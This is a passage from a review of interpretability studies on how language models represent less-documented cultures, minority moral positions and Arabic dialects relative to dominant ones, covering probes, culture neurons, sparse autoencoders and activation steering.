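A rewritten version of the paper appeared in 2026 with a new method, CulTrace. Yu and colleagues trained 102 decoders, one for each layer of Llama 8B, Gemma 4B and Ministral 8B. Each decoder is a language model with a small set of extra weights, and it describes the content of a hidden state in a sentence. The hidden states come from the instruction that follows the question, because a decoder that received the question's tokens could answer the question itself. Another language model then labels each description, for instance by whether it names the right culture, a related one or an unrelated one.

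Less represented cultures first appeared in the descriptions at later layers. For everyday-life questions, the United States first appeared at layer 14 on average in both Gemma and Ministral, and Algeria at layer 26 (the three models average 34 layers). Greece, Indonesia and Ethiopia fell in between. The decoders' average accuracy in identifying Algeria was only 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the model. On a second set of questions, accuracy was 0.37 to 0.63 for the United States and 0.15 to 0.29 for Nepal.

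The questions name the country, so the model had a way to know that a question was about Algeria even when the score was near zero. The information may not have reached the positions the researchers examined, or the decoder may have failed to put it into words. The decoders are also language models and may have learned to prefer frequent names, which could make a rare country appear later than it does in the hidden states. The researchers could separate these explanations by training a linear probe for the country's name on the same hidden states.

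In the descriptions for Algeria, Gemma's most frequent wrong names were the United States, the Middle East, the Maasai, Japan and Morocco, while Ministral's were the Inuit, Japan, France, North Africa and Morocco. Morocco is Algeria's neighbor, and North Africa and the Middle East are regions. Naming a region isn't necessarily a confusion, since a model might narrow "North African" to "Algerian" in later layers.

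The other names look like defaults. Japan is among the five most frequent errors for all ten cultures, including the United States, in both models. So are the Maasai in Gemma and the Inuit in Ministral. Neither people is dominant in any training set. The United States was itself most often mistaken for the Maasai in one model and the Inuit in the other. A decoder that finds little cultural content may just produce a stock example of a culture.

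South Korea offers better evidence of a pull toward a neighbor. Japan was the most frequent error for South Korea in both models and for China in Gemma, ahead of the usual defaults. But these errors are in intermediate descriptions, and a model whose description at layer 15 is "Japanese" can still give a correct final answer about Korea.

### Neurons that respond to a culture

A neuron is a single intermediate number that a layer computes. If a few neurons support knowledge of one culture and no other, the model must represent that culture at least partly separately from others.

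*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) searches four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters for neurons that respond mainly to particular cultures. For each neuron, the method estimates the probability of activity on texts about each culture, rescales these probabilities to add up to one and computes their entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$. With two cultures, a neuron active equally often for both has an entropy of 0.69, and one active nine times as often for one as for the other has an entropy of 0.33. The study keeps the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, then excludes those that also respond to a language. A fixed cutoff always yields some "culture neurons", so their number can't show how separately a model treats cultures.

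Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, object that activity is a poor guide, because many tokens in a text about a culture have nothing cultural about them. They score a neuron by its effect on the right answer instead:

$$s=n\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's value and $P$ is the probability of the right answer. The score approximates how much $P$ would fall if the neuron were set to zero. For example, if $P$ is 0.60, the neuron's value is 2 and the derivative is 0.03, setting the neuron to zero should lower $P$ by about 0.06, to 0.54.

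A neuron could also score high because it helps with multiple-choice questions in general or merely responds to country names. Yamamoto and colleagues address the first possibility by subtracting each neuron's score on the same items with the question removed, and the second by dropping neurons that matter for simple reading exercises whose answer is a country. Setting the remaining neurons to zero reduced performance on cultural tests by up to 30 percent in six models of 8 to 27 billion parameters and had little effect on general language tests. These neurons made up less than 1 percent of the total and were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

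Researchers have also identified neurons that matter much more for a model's knowledge of one country than for its knowledge of the average country. Silencing these neurons damaged knowledge of the target country and of related ones. This is compatible with absorption, but also with superposition and with neurons that store customs the countries share. A better test of absorption would be whether silencing the neurons for Korea makes a model give Japanese answers to questions about Korea.

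### Features instead of neurons

Since one neuron can serve several features, some researchers split hidden states into more specific components with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum,

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where the directions $d_i$ outnumber the dimensions of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and training pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero for any given token. Ideally, each direction then stands for one recognizable feature, such as Japanese food.

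Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) report in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that some features respond selectively to cultures and remain stable when the wording or type of task changes, which makes it less likely that they only detect particular words. Removing these features selectively harmed performance on tasks that depend on culture, so the model evidently uses them. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses features of this kind to diagnose a model's default culture and steer its answers, which is one way to try to restore lost positions.

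The method can miss features of rare cultures even when the language model represents them, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden states well on average, and a feature that appears in one text in a million contributes almost nothing to that average. A clear Japanese feature is therefore good evidence that the model encodes something specifically Japanese, but the lack of a Darija feature would be only weak evidence that it encodes nothing specific to Darija.

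### The culture a model assumes

Many questions do not mention a country, so a model has to assume one. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested what Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B assume, using 9,261 situations based on documented norms in 75 countries. One is about what a host should do with a wrapped present. According to the source they used, a host in Indonesia sets it aside to open later.

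Researchers compared the hidden state of three models at the start of the answer, with and without a country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed it least in all three, and naming other English-speaking countries also changed it less than most. Names that changed the hidden state more also improved the answers more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across countries. When no country is named, the models therefore answer roughly as if the question came from the United States.

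Models can show this default without having merged their representations of Indonesia and America. Naming the country in the prompt raised the share of free answers that matched the documented norm from 40–52 percent to 58–75 percent. Since one word is often enough to change the answer, the default is a rather shallow form of output suppression.

Arif and colleagues also report that models choose the right behavior more often than they write it, but guessing may explain the difference. With the country named, the models picked the right one of two options in 76, 84 and 87 percent of cases, while 58, 63 and 75 percent of their free answers were right. Random guessing would get half the two-option questions right. If the models guessed at random whenever they could not identify the right option, they identified it in 51, 67 and 75 percent of cases, which leaves no consistent gap. The same correction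 hardly affects the mythology study, where a guess is right only one time in ten.

In a further experiment, the prompt named the country and then stated the opposite of its real norm. Correct free answers fell to 18 percent in Llama, 16 percent in Gemma and 43 percent in Qwen. When the researchers kept all later tokens from drawing on the false statement, Llama returned to 58 percent and Gemma to 67 percent, about the same as without the statement. This recovery is unsurprising, since blocking a sentence completely is nearly the same as deleting it. Blocking it in only a few layers showed that the stated norm takes effect in the middle of the network, well before the readout. Blocking it in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 achieved 73 percent of the full block's effect, and blocking it in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 achieved 86 percent.

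### Where the studies place the failure

| Study | Hidden states examined | Where the failure occurs, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Chelombitko and colleagues | A god's name in a sentence | The readout |
| Yu and colleagues, CultureScope | The words of the model's answer | Overlapping representations, or missing knowledge for the least documented cultures |
| Yu and colleagues, CulTrace | The instruction after the question | Middle to late layers, where less represented cultures emerge late |
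| Arif and colleagues | The start of the answer | Middle layers, where a stated norm overrides what the model knows |

These results conflict less than the last column suggests, because the studies examined different information at different points. A name such as "Tonttu" already indicates its culture, so a probe can succeed early and easily. A question about family games in Algeria names the country, but the model has to find the game. In the experiment with false norms, a sentence in the prompt contradicts an answer the model already has. The same model could fail each of these tasks for a different reason, and Chelombitko and colleagues say that entangled representations and suppression at the output can coexist.

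The distinction affects how to improve a model. Chelombitko and colleagues recommend output-side changes, such as asking in two languages or giving the model documents to consult. The CulTrace version recommends intervening in the middle layers, while the original version of the same paper says that for the least documented cultures, models mainly need more knowledge. If a model can't retrieve a Finnish name because the name appeared only a few times in its training data, changing the readout won't supply it.

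The Roman errors would be a good way to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could take the exact prompts to which a model answers "Zeus" instead of "Jupiter" and examine the hidden state just before the answer. If a probe trained on correct answers finds "Jupiter" there and a small intervention makes the model output it, the failure is output suppression. If the state matches the one for the Greek question at every layer, the model has absorbed the Roman god into the Greek one. Early layers will almost certainly differ because the prompt contains the word "Roman", and the test would show at which layer that difference stops affecting the name the model gives.

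## How moral positions are represented inside models

Moral views don't have names that researchers can check, as gods and dishes do. Most studies of morality inside language models therefore look for the kind of concern a text raises, such as loyalty or purity, which is easier to find. Models represent these concerns at least partly separately. But people who disagree about a case often share the same concern, and no published study seems to look inside a model for the moral position of a minority. The nearest evidence comes from work that relates a model's general representation of right and wrong to its mistakes about the norms of particular countries.

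### Topics and positions

Researchers usually take their moral categories from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed. According to the theory, moral judgment draws on a few innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity), with liberty as a later addition. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while the others bind people into groups.

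Each foundation is a moral *topic*, whereas a moral *position* is the view a person or group holds about a case. "Children must obey their father" and "children may defy their father" have the same topic but express opposite positions.

A probe can detect a moral topic whether or not the model distinguishes between positions on it. Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers. The model represents a sentence saying that children must obey their father as (1, 0.5), a sentence saying that they may defy him as (1, −0.5), and a neutral sentence about the weather as (0, 0). A probe for the topic of authority can use the first number alone to separate the first two sentences from the third. The same probe works equally well on a model that represents *both* authority sentences as (1, 0.5), even though that model has lost the view that children may defy their father.

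Conversely, a model that does not separate loyalty from authority as topics could still represent the difference between "must obey" and "may defy".

### Six directions in OLMo

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for the six foundations in three base models of the OLMo family, with up to 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the test sentences, and the study kept 40 pairs for each foundation, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and subject. For each foundation and layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones. The weights of each probe form a direction in hidden-state space, and the cosines between the six directions show how similarly the model represents the foundations.

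If the six directions nearly coincide, with a mean cosine close to 1, the model has only a general detector of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson calls this *collapse*. A mean cosine near 0 would indicate *isolation*, with six unrelated detectors. *Integration* is the intermediate case, in which the directions differ but share a component.

The mean cosine between probes for different moral foundations was 0.22 to 0.27 in the smallest model, depending on the layer, and similar in the other two. A cosine of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so the foundations are far from collapsing into a single direction. Six probes built the same way for non-moral properties, such as tense and sentiment, had a mean cosine of 0.013, which suggests that the moral foundations share something specific. That shared component could still be emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences tend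 to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson names a control for emotion as the main one still missing.

The cosine depends heavily on which neutral sentences the probes use. When the non-moral probes shared one pool of neutral statements instead of using matched twins, their mean cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the 0.26 found for the moral probes. The moral figure is therefore hard to interpret without the matched comparison.

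A check with other sentences also produced weaker results than its summary suggests. Reblitz-Richardson extracted directions from an older, validated set of moral scenarios and compared them with the directions from the original dataset in the 7-billion-parameter model. The cosine between the two datasets' directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21, while different foundations within the original dataset had a mean cosine of about 0.41 with the same method. The original dataset's direction for care was therefore closer to its directions for other foundations than to the older set's direction for care. Noise probably explains some of this, since the older set contributed only five scenarios per foundation, but the directions may also reflect how each dataset's sentences are written.

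The study comes closest to examining moral positions in its work on dilemmas. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. The direction that separates such dilemmas from neutral text drew almost equally on these two foundations, although together they accounted for only about 12 percent of it. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the balance as a sign that the model holds both claims in tension without deciding between them. But the probe only had to recognize a dilemma, so it might well find the same balance in a model that always sides with the nurse.

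The same developer trained all three models on similar data. The probes also don't show that the models use these directions when they generate text, and the study describes its steering checks as preliminary.

### Loyalty and authority in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, covered more families: seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five foundations and for a control category of breaches of mere convention. The direction for a foundation is the difference between two averages,

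$$v=\bar h_{\text{foundation}}-\bar h_{\text{contrast}}$$

where the contrast is the control category or the other foundations. They then tested the directions on real Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

All five foundations were distinguishable from the control in all seven base models, so the distinctions arise before any post-training. But the separation was modest. Authority was the clearest foundation, and even at the layer that separated it best, a post about authority outscored a control post only 61 percent of the time in the median base model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The OLMo study's near-perfect accuracy came from sentences written to differ in only one respect, unlike ordinary posts.

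Yu and colleagues compared moral foundations with one another and found that loyalty and authority almost merged in all 14 models. Posts about the two were 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, the gap was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. Loyalty and authority were also the closest pair in the small OLMo model at the layer for which Reblitz-Richardson reports all the cosines, but their cosine was only 0.33. People on Reddit may raise both concerns together, so the near-merger could come from the posts as well as from the models.

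If the overlap between loyalty and authority does come from the models, it resembles mutual collapse, although neither topic is rare. It would matter most for moral views in which loyalty and authority conflict. For example, Antigone buries her brother in defiance of the king, and a model that treated loyalty and authority as one concern would have trouble explaining her conflict.

A model can also represent a moral topic mainly as one tradition understands it. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the directions into more specific features. Two of the sanctity features in the base Llama 8B had the label "Christian children's religious and moral education". Two features prove little, but they illustrate how a probe for purity could succeed on a model that represents purity in largely Christian terms.

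They also steered the models, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state during a run:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Adding the direction for a foundation raised the model's agreement with questionnaire items about that foundation, and subtracting the direction lowered agreement, in a nearly linear way for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also shifted the models' answers about their political ideology, in line with the known association between conservatism and the binding foundations. Strengthening a concern makes a model endorse it more, so topic and position are not fully independent inside these models. These results don't show whether the model can represent two groups that care equally about authority but disagree about when to obey.

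### Left, right and the values of countries

Researchers have to keep the topic fixed and vary the view to find how a model represents a position. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) pairs a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on each topic and learns a direction from the differences between their hidden states. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier probing work that found political perspective corresponds to roughly linear directions. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), asking a model to adopt a liberal or a conservative viewpoint reorganized its representations of common words.

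So models can encode positions and not just topics. But American liberals and conservatives are both very large groups that write a great deal, so evidence that a model distinguishes their positions is only weak evidence about how it represents a view held by people in a few villages.

A left–right direction could even hide such a view. Every hidden state has some score on it, including the one for "the land is not ours to sell". The appeal to ancestors might push the score to the right and the objection to a sale might push it to the left, so the total could match that of an ordinary moderate. The measurement would then absorb the minority view into a moderate one, even though the model may represent the two distinctly.

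In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) use the two axes on which the World Values Survey places societies, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival (security comes first) to self-expression. They turned survey questions into 600 two-option dilemmas, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. They then compared the probabilities that three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave to "A" and "B", with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as target cultures.

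Despite its title, the study by Dang and colleagues measures the models' answers, not their hidden states. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) used "probe" in a similar way, to mean a survey question rewritten as a sentence with a blank. Dang and colleagues found that giving models a detailed country profile brought their answers closer to the country's survey results than simply telling them to be a person living there. They infer that the cultural information is present in the models but needs richer prompting. But the profile stated the country's typical survey answers in words, so the models may only have followed the description.

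The steering experiments give more information about the model's internal representations. The steering directions came from the two options alone, with no country named. Steering along one axis also moved the answers along the other. This coupling resembles the correlation between the axes in human survey data, and it appeared with prompting as well as steering.

The coupling suggests one way a model could absorb an unusual position into a more common one that resembles it. Suppose secular and self-expressive values usually go together, but a community is both devout and strongly committed to self-expression. If a model has learned the usual combination, steering it toward devoutness might also move it away from self-expression, leaving it with the values of a more typical religious society. The experiment shows the coupling but doesn't test a group that departs from it.

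### One ethics and seventy-five countries

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, found that English-language models predicted moral norms across countries less accurately than they predicted English norms. Fine-tuning the models on survey data improved their predictions across countries but made their predictions of English norms less accurate. This may be because the models rely on something shared to represent both sets of norms.

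*The Discordance between Embedded Ethics and Cultural Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), by the same two researchers, looks inside models to test the hypothesis that the way a model represents right and wrong in general interferes with what it infers about particular cultures. The researchers use established datasets of ethical judgments to extract an ethics subspace, a small set of directions that together encode the difference between right and wrong. Projecting the hidden state for a cultural norm onto this subspace keeps only what the state has in common with the model's general ethics.

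Suppose the subspace has one dimension, running from −1 for wrong to 1 for right. A model might place "setting a present aside unopened" at −0.4 because many Americans would find it a little rude. It would then tend to call the behavior unacceptable even in a question about Indonesia, where a host is expected to do this.

Across 12 models and norms from 75 countries, the models' errors on culturally distinctive norms correlated with how they represented those norms relative to the ethics subspace. The mismatch between these representations and the subspace tended to be larger in instruction-tuned models. Accuracy rose when the researchers shifted the representations of cultural norms into closer alignment with the subspace.

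This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that a dominant ethics skews how a model treats other norms. It is also consistent with what models write. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) report that a multilingual model's moral evaluations match survey results most closely for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. That correlation could have other explanations.

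A norm's position in the subspace may result from the model's error rather than cause it. Once a model has processed a question about a norm, its hidden state may already encode the answer it is about to give, and directions for right and wrong would pick that up. If a model has learned nothing about Indonesian manners and answers "unacceptable" by chance, it would then place the norm on the wrong side without any interference from American ethics. Rarely described norms could also be both oddly placed and often misjudged just because the model has learned little about them. It would help to measure a norm's position before the model processes the question, or to compare norms that the training data describes equally often.

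The intervention is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the answers, but it fits absorption less well than it first seems to. If the model had absorbed distinctive norms into its general ethics, their representations should already be too close to that ethics, and moving them closer should make the answers worse. The answers improved instead, which suggests that the model's acceptability judgments depend mainly on these few directions and make little use of what it encodes about a norm elsewhere, which would be closer to output suppression.

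A gain of this kind can also arise because pushing a norm toward "right" makes the model more likely to answer "acceptable", which improves the score whenever "acceptable" happens to be correct. The most informative cases are therefore norms where the society condemns something the model's general ethics permits.

### What steering may actually move

The answer format can also be misleading. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a dataset that classifies behavior in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering directions from prompts in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions.

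With the original letters, steering raised the preference for the target answer over the answer it steered away from by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the target's old letter still gained 3.00, while the intended meaning lost 0.33. Steering had mostly increased the preference for a letter, and the letter gained more than the meaning under all five reassignments.

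On a second set of moral judgments, steering instead followed the meaning of the answers overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that a gain with one answer format isn't enough to identify what an intervention controls. This concern applies most to directions that researchers extract after the model has seen the answer options. Yu and colleagues extracted theirs from scenarios without options, so those directions can't have picked up a particular letter or number that way. To be convincing, a gain from the ethics subspace would still have to appear when the answer format changes.

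### Minority positions

The norms in these experiments are grouped by country, so they are mostly majority positions in the countries where people hold them. The data include no one who rejects the usual etiquette of their own country. Absorption in the strict sense also requires that one view has turned into another particular view, and an error relative to a general ethics doesn't show that.

To test that for the land question, researchers would need texts that agree on the topic and the verdict but differ in the reason. One group would oppose the sale on behalf of the ancestors, another would oppose it on behalf of the village, and a third would allow it if the heirs agree. Researchers could then train a probe on the land texts and test it on new cases, such as the sale of a shrine or a herd, where the word "ancestors" no longer reveals the answer. It would be good evidence of absorption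 if the probe kept mistaking the ancestors' claim for the heirs' condition but seldom made the reverse mistake, and if activation patching showed that the model's answers depended on the same confusion.

The main obstacle is the text used to extract the directions. Both studies of moral foundations used sentences most of which were written by a language model, which is reasonable for familiar topics like care and fairness. But if a model absorbs the minority view into the dominant one, then when asked to argue that the land is a trust, it would write "ask your brothers first." The probe would then learn the heirs' proviso mislabeled as the minority view, and its accuracy would not be evidence about the minority view itself. People who hold the view would have to write the sentences, or at least check them.

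## Dialects and the standard language

Absorption is easier to test in dialects than in moral views, because speakers can put one sentence into many dialects without changing its meaning, and researchers know in advance which variety is likely to replace the others. For Arabic dialects, that variety is Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn as a second language and use for formal purposes. Most of the Arabic studies rely on MADAR, a collection of travel phrases that translators put into the standard and the dialects of 25 cities. "How much does breakfast cost?" is "kam taklifat al-iftar" in the standard, "bkam al-fitar" in Egypt and "bqaddash futur as-sabah" in North Africa. If a model uses the standard version when writing to a Moroccan, any Arabic speaker can see that it has replaced the dialect.

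Language models often replace dialects with the standard language, but the evidence suggests that they still keep the dialects distinct internally. They therefore seem to be suppressing dialects in their output more than absorbing them into the standard language.

Dialect speakers can also get worse answers than other users, or face prejudice because of how they write, but neither harm is absorption. A model that turned every dialect sentence into its exact standard equivalent at an early layer would answer dialect and standard speakers equally well and associate the same traits with both. Prejudice against a dialect's speakers is therefore possible only if the model has not fully absorbed the dialect.

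### Understanding dialect, answering in the standard

In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on the Arabic dialects of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. One classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be in dialect, and another estimated how likely it was to come from the right country. The score is the product of these two probabilities. A reply with an 80 percent chance of being dialect and a 60 percent chance of being Egyptian scores 0.48, while a reply in pure standard Arabic scores 0, regardless of its quality.

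When users wrote in dialect, almost all scores were below 0.5. The models usually failed by writing Standard Arabic rather than the wrong dialect, since the score correlated at 0.91 with just the estimate of how dialectal the text was. The models did even worse when asked in English for a particular dialect, and only GPT-4o scored above 0.13 on any of these requests. One researcher needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic.

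The models did understand dialect. They translated it into English better than they translated English into it, and native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic found that GPT-4o and Command R+ fulfilled requests well and wrote fluent Arabic. Adding five example exchanges to the prompt raised Command R+'s dialect scores in every setting, so it could write dialect better than it did by default.

The output alone looks a lot like absorption. The models mostly replied in the common variety closest to the dialect, even though several had been trained on far more English than Arabic. They seldom made the reverse mistake of giving strongly dialectal replies to prompts close to the standard.

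Some of these replies may be in a suitable register, because Arabic speakers also switch to standard Arabic for formal writing. Dialect speakers don't necessarily want an assistant to copy them. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists who were native speakers of various English dialects judged which grammatical features a model should use. For some dialects, they rejected up to 90 percent of the features in a standard reference work. Other native speakers preferred the more restrained replies in 81 percent of comparisons and the fully dialectal ones in 4 percent. Register is a weaker justification when a model replies formally to an informal message, which Robinson and colleagues say sounds unnatural.

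Researchers suspected that post-training was partly responsible for models' preference for the standard language, since its example answers tend to be formal. The base versions of Command R and Command R+ kept to the user's dialect better than the tuned versions. But human raters found that the Command R+ base model did so partly by repeating the user's words, and both versions of Llama 3.1 were among the best at keeping to dialect. Post-training may therefore strengthen this preference in some models without being its only cause.

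### Measuring dominance inside a model

A model might answer in the standard language because it converts dialect into the standard internally. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested this in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, using measures adapted from Shani and Basirat (2025). That earlier paper, *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined whether models implicitly translate other languages into a dominant one. The main experiment in the Arabic study ran 400 MADAR sentences in each of 26 varieties, the 25 dialects and MSA, through two older multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM.

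The clustering score measures how separate the varieties are. An algorithm groups the hidden states without seeing labels, and the researchers check how well the groups match the varieties. The score, normalized mutual information, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the groups are unrelated to the varieties. It averaged about 0.1 in mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM, much lower than for distinct languages.

The varieties overlap heavily but haven't merged. A linear probe identified the right variety for 15 to 25 percent of individual tokens, compared with 4 percent by chance, even though the varieties share many words. The strongest overlaps were between nearby cities, such as Rabat and Fes in Morocco. People in both cities speak Darija, so this overlap is not the drift toward Modern Standard Arabic that Boisnard describes.

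Overlap alone doesn't show which variety, if any, is dominant. For this, Sallouh and colleagues estimated the probability $p(v\mid x)$ that the hidden state of a token $x$ belongs to variety $v$. The likelihood ratio compares the token's true variety $d$ with one competitor $c$:

$$\Lambda(x,c)=\frac{p(d\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the token fits the competitor better. The dominance score of a variety $v$ is the average probability it attracts from the tokens of all the others:

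$$D(v)=\text{average of } p(v\mid x)\text{ over tokens } x \text{ from other varieties}$$

Suppose there are only three varieties, and a word from a Cairo sentence gets probabilities of 0.3 for Cairo, 0.5 for Alexandria and 0.2 for the standard. The ratio of Cairo's probability to Alexandria's is 0.6, and its ratio to the standard's is 1.5. The word has drifted toward another dialect, and it contributes 0.2 to the standard's dominance score, less than the one-third from an even split.

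In the real data, about 30 percent of the ratios were below 1, with little change from layer to layer. For distinct languages, the same measure rose sharply in the middle layers. Dominance scores stayed close to 0.038 (1/26), an even share among the 26 varieties. Sallouh and colleagues conclude that these models represent the standard language as one variety among many and process dialect text without going through it.

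The dominance scores are the better evidence for this. Each token has 25 competitors, only one of which can be the standard, so there are 650 pairings of a true variety with a competitor. The standard competes against a dialect in only 25 of these. Even if it won all 25, those wins would be only about 4 percent of the total, so the 30 percent figure could be compatible with complete dominance.

The dominance scores would reveal dominance that strong, but they could miss a mild pull toward the standard. For example, half of each token's probability might go to its own variety, with the standard getting twice as much of the rest as any other competitor. The standard's score would then be 0.5 × 2/26, equal to the even share of 0.038. It would stand out only when compared with the other dialects' scores of about 0.019.

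A more serious limitation is that the hidden states come from models reading dialect, while the preference for the standard appears when models write. The nine models in *AL-QASIDA* also did not include mGPT or BLOOM. Sallouh and colleagues found no strong dominance in three further models either, using 100 sentences per variety, but one of these, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, was also among the best at answering in dialect. It would be more informative to measure dominance in a model such as Command R+ while it writes a standard reply to a dialect speaker.

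### When separating the varieties helps

Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the dominance of the standard inside a model makes it worse at writing dialects. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model, to rewrite sentences from the standard into 25 dialects and back. During training, they repeatedly fitted a probe that distinguished the standard from the dialects, and they penalized hidden states for pointing in the directions that the probe used:

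$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+0.01\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert HP\rVert\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $H$ contains the hidden states and $P$ keeps only their component in the probe's directions.

They scored the output with chrF++, which mainly counts the character sequences that the output shares with a human translation. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty raised this score by 2.0 points on average and by 4.9 points for the Cairo dialect. The dialects of Tunis and Beirut, which were already among the most separate from the standard language, gained the least. The model's output in the standard language got worse.

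This is an intervention, not just a correlation, but the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show whether the choice of directions mattered. A penalty on unrelated directions might also have helped, for example by reducing overfitting to a small dataset. The correlations across four models are mixed. The models that performed better separated the dialects more clearly in their middle layers, but performance was also better where the hidden states for the dialects and the standard language pointed in more similar directions. Elshabrawy and colleagues infer that a model needs enough overlap to transfer knowledge from the standard language and enough separation to preserve what is specific to each dialect.

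The two studies are compatible if the varieties overlap without the standard dominating. In a simplified example, each hidden state has three numbers, one for the sentence's meaning, one for features of the standard and one for features of Cairo dialect. The breakfast question is (10, 1, 0) in the standard and (10, 0, 1) in Cairo dialect. The cosine between them is 0.99, so they overlap almost completely, but neither replaces the other.

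Now the model has to write the question in Cairo dialect. Because it was trained mostly on standard text, its hidden state is (10, 0.8, 0.6). The standard's features are stronger, so the readout picks standard words. If a penalty shrinks the second number to 0.3, the same readout picks Cairo words. The penalty would also weaken the signal for writing the standard, which fits the drop that Elshabrawy and colleagues observed.

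This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly. In the rewriting task, the model may also copy words from the standard sentence in its prompt, which can't happen when it only reads dialect. Measuring dominance in Gemma 3 1B as it writes, with and without the penalty, would show whether the penalty removes a dominant standard or just weakens a default.

### Steering a model into dialect

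If the preference for the standard language is a default, it should be possible to turn it off without retraining. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tried this on ALLaM and Fanar, two Arabic models with about 7 and 9 billion parameters. They steered the first 30 tokens of each reply along the average difference between the hidden states for dialect sentences and for the same sentences in the standard language. As an alternative, they amplified the neurons most selective for the target dialect.

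The table gives the *AL-QASIDA* scores for prompts in dialect. "Instruction" means that the prompt also asked for a reply in the dialect.

| Model | Dialect | No help | Instruction | Neurons | Added direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | Egyptian | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| | Moroccan | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| | Saudi | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Fanar | Egyptian | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
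| | Moroccan | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| | Saudi | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Fanar almost never wrote Egyptian or Moroccan by default, but it produced a good deal of both with a plain instruction or an added direction. We would expect this from output suppression. The Saudi scores stayed low, especially in Fanar, so these results don't establish that the models represent every dialect equally well.

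Adding the direction also produced some dialect when the prompt was in Standard Arabic, with scores of 0.22 for Egyptian and 0.29 for Moroccan in ALLaM, and 0.06 and 0.10 in Fanar. Amplifying neurons had no effect with these prompts. When the prompt was in dialect, ALLaM needed steering only for the first 10 to 20 tokens and then continued in dialect without it, so the first few words apparently determine which variety it uses.

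The neurons selected for each variety provide separate evidence against absorption. Elozeiri and colleagues measured the share of two varieties' selected neurons that belonged to both. In ALLaM, this share averaged 9 percent between the standard and a dialect and 40 percent between two dialects. In Fanar, the averages were 14 and 55 percent. If the models represented dialects as versions of the standard, the standard should have shared more neurons with them. But the selected neurons cover only 5 to 21 percent of the direction that separates a dialect from the standard, so most of the difference lies outside them.

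Steering can make the text worse. Human raters found the steered replies more authentic than the unsteered ones for all four dialects and both models. But they found Fanar's steered Moroccan replies less fluent and coherent, and the average rating fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 5. An AI judge, however, rated these replies higher than the unsteered ones.

### A dominant dialect within Egypt

A prestigious dialect can also displace neighboring dialects. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, compared Cairo Arabic with Sa'idi, Egypt's second most spoken dialect, which many Egyptians stereotype as rural and uneducated. They took sentences from a Sa'idi corpus and made a second version of each, usually by changing one feature, such as the future tense marker, to its Cairo equivalent. A third version replaced the feature with a meaningless form. They then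 checked which version each of five models gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

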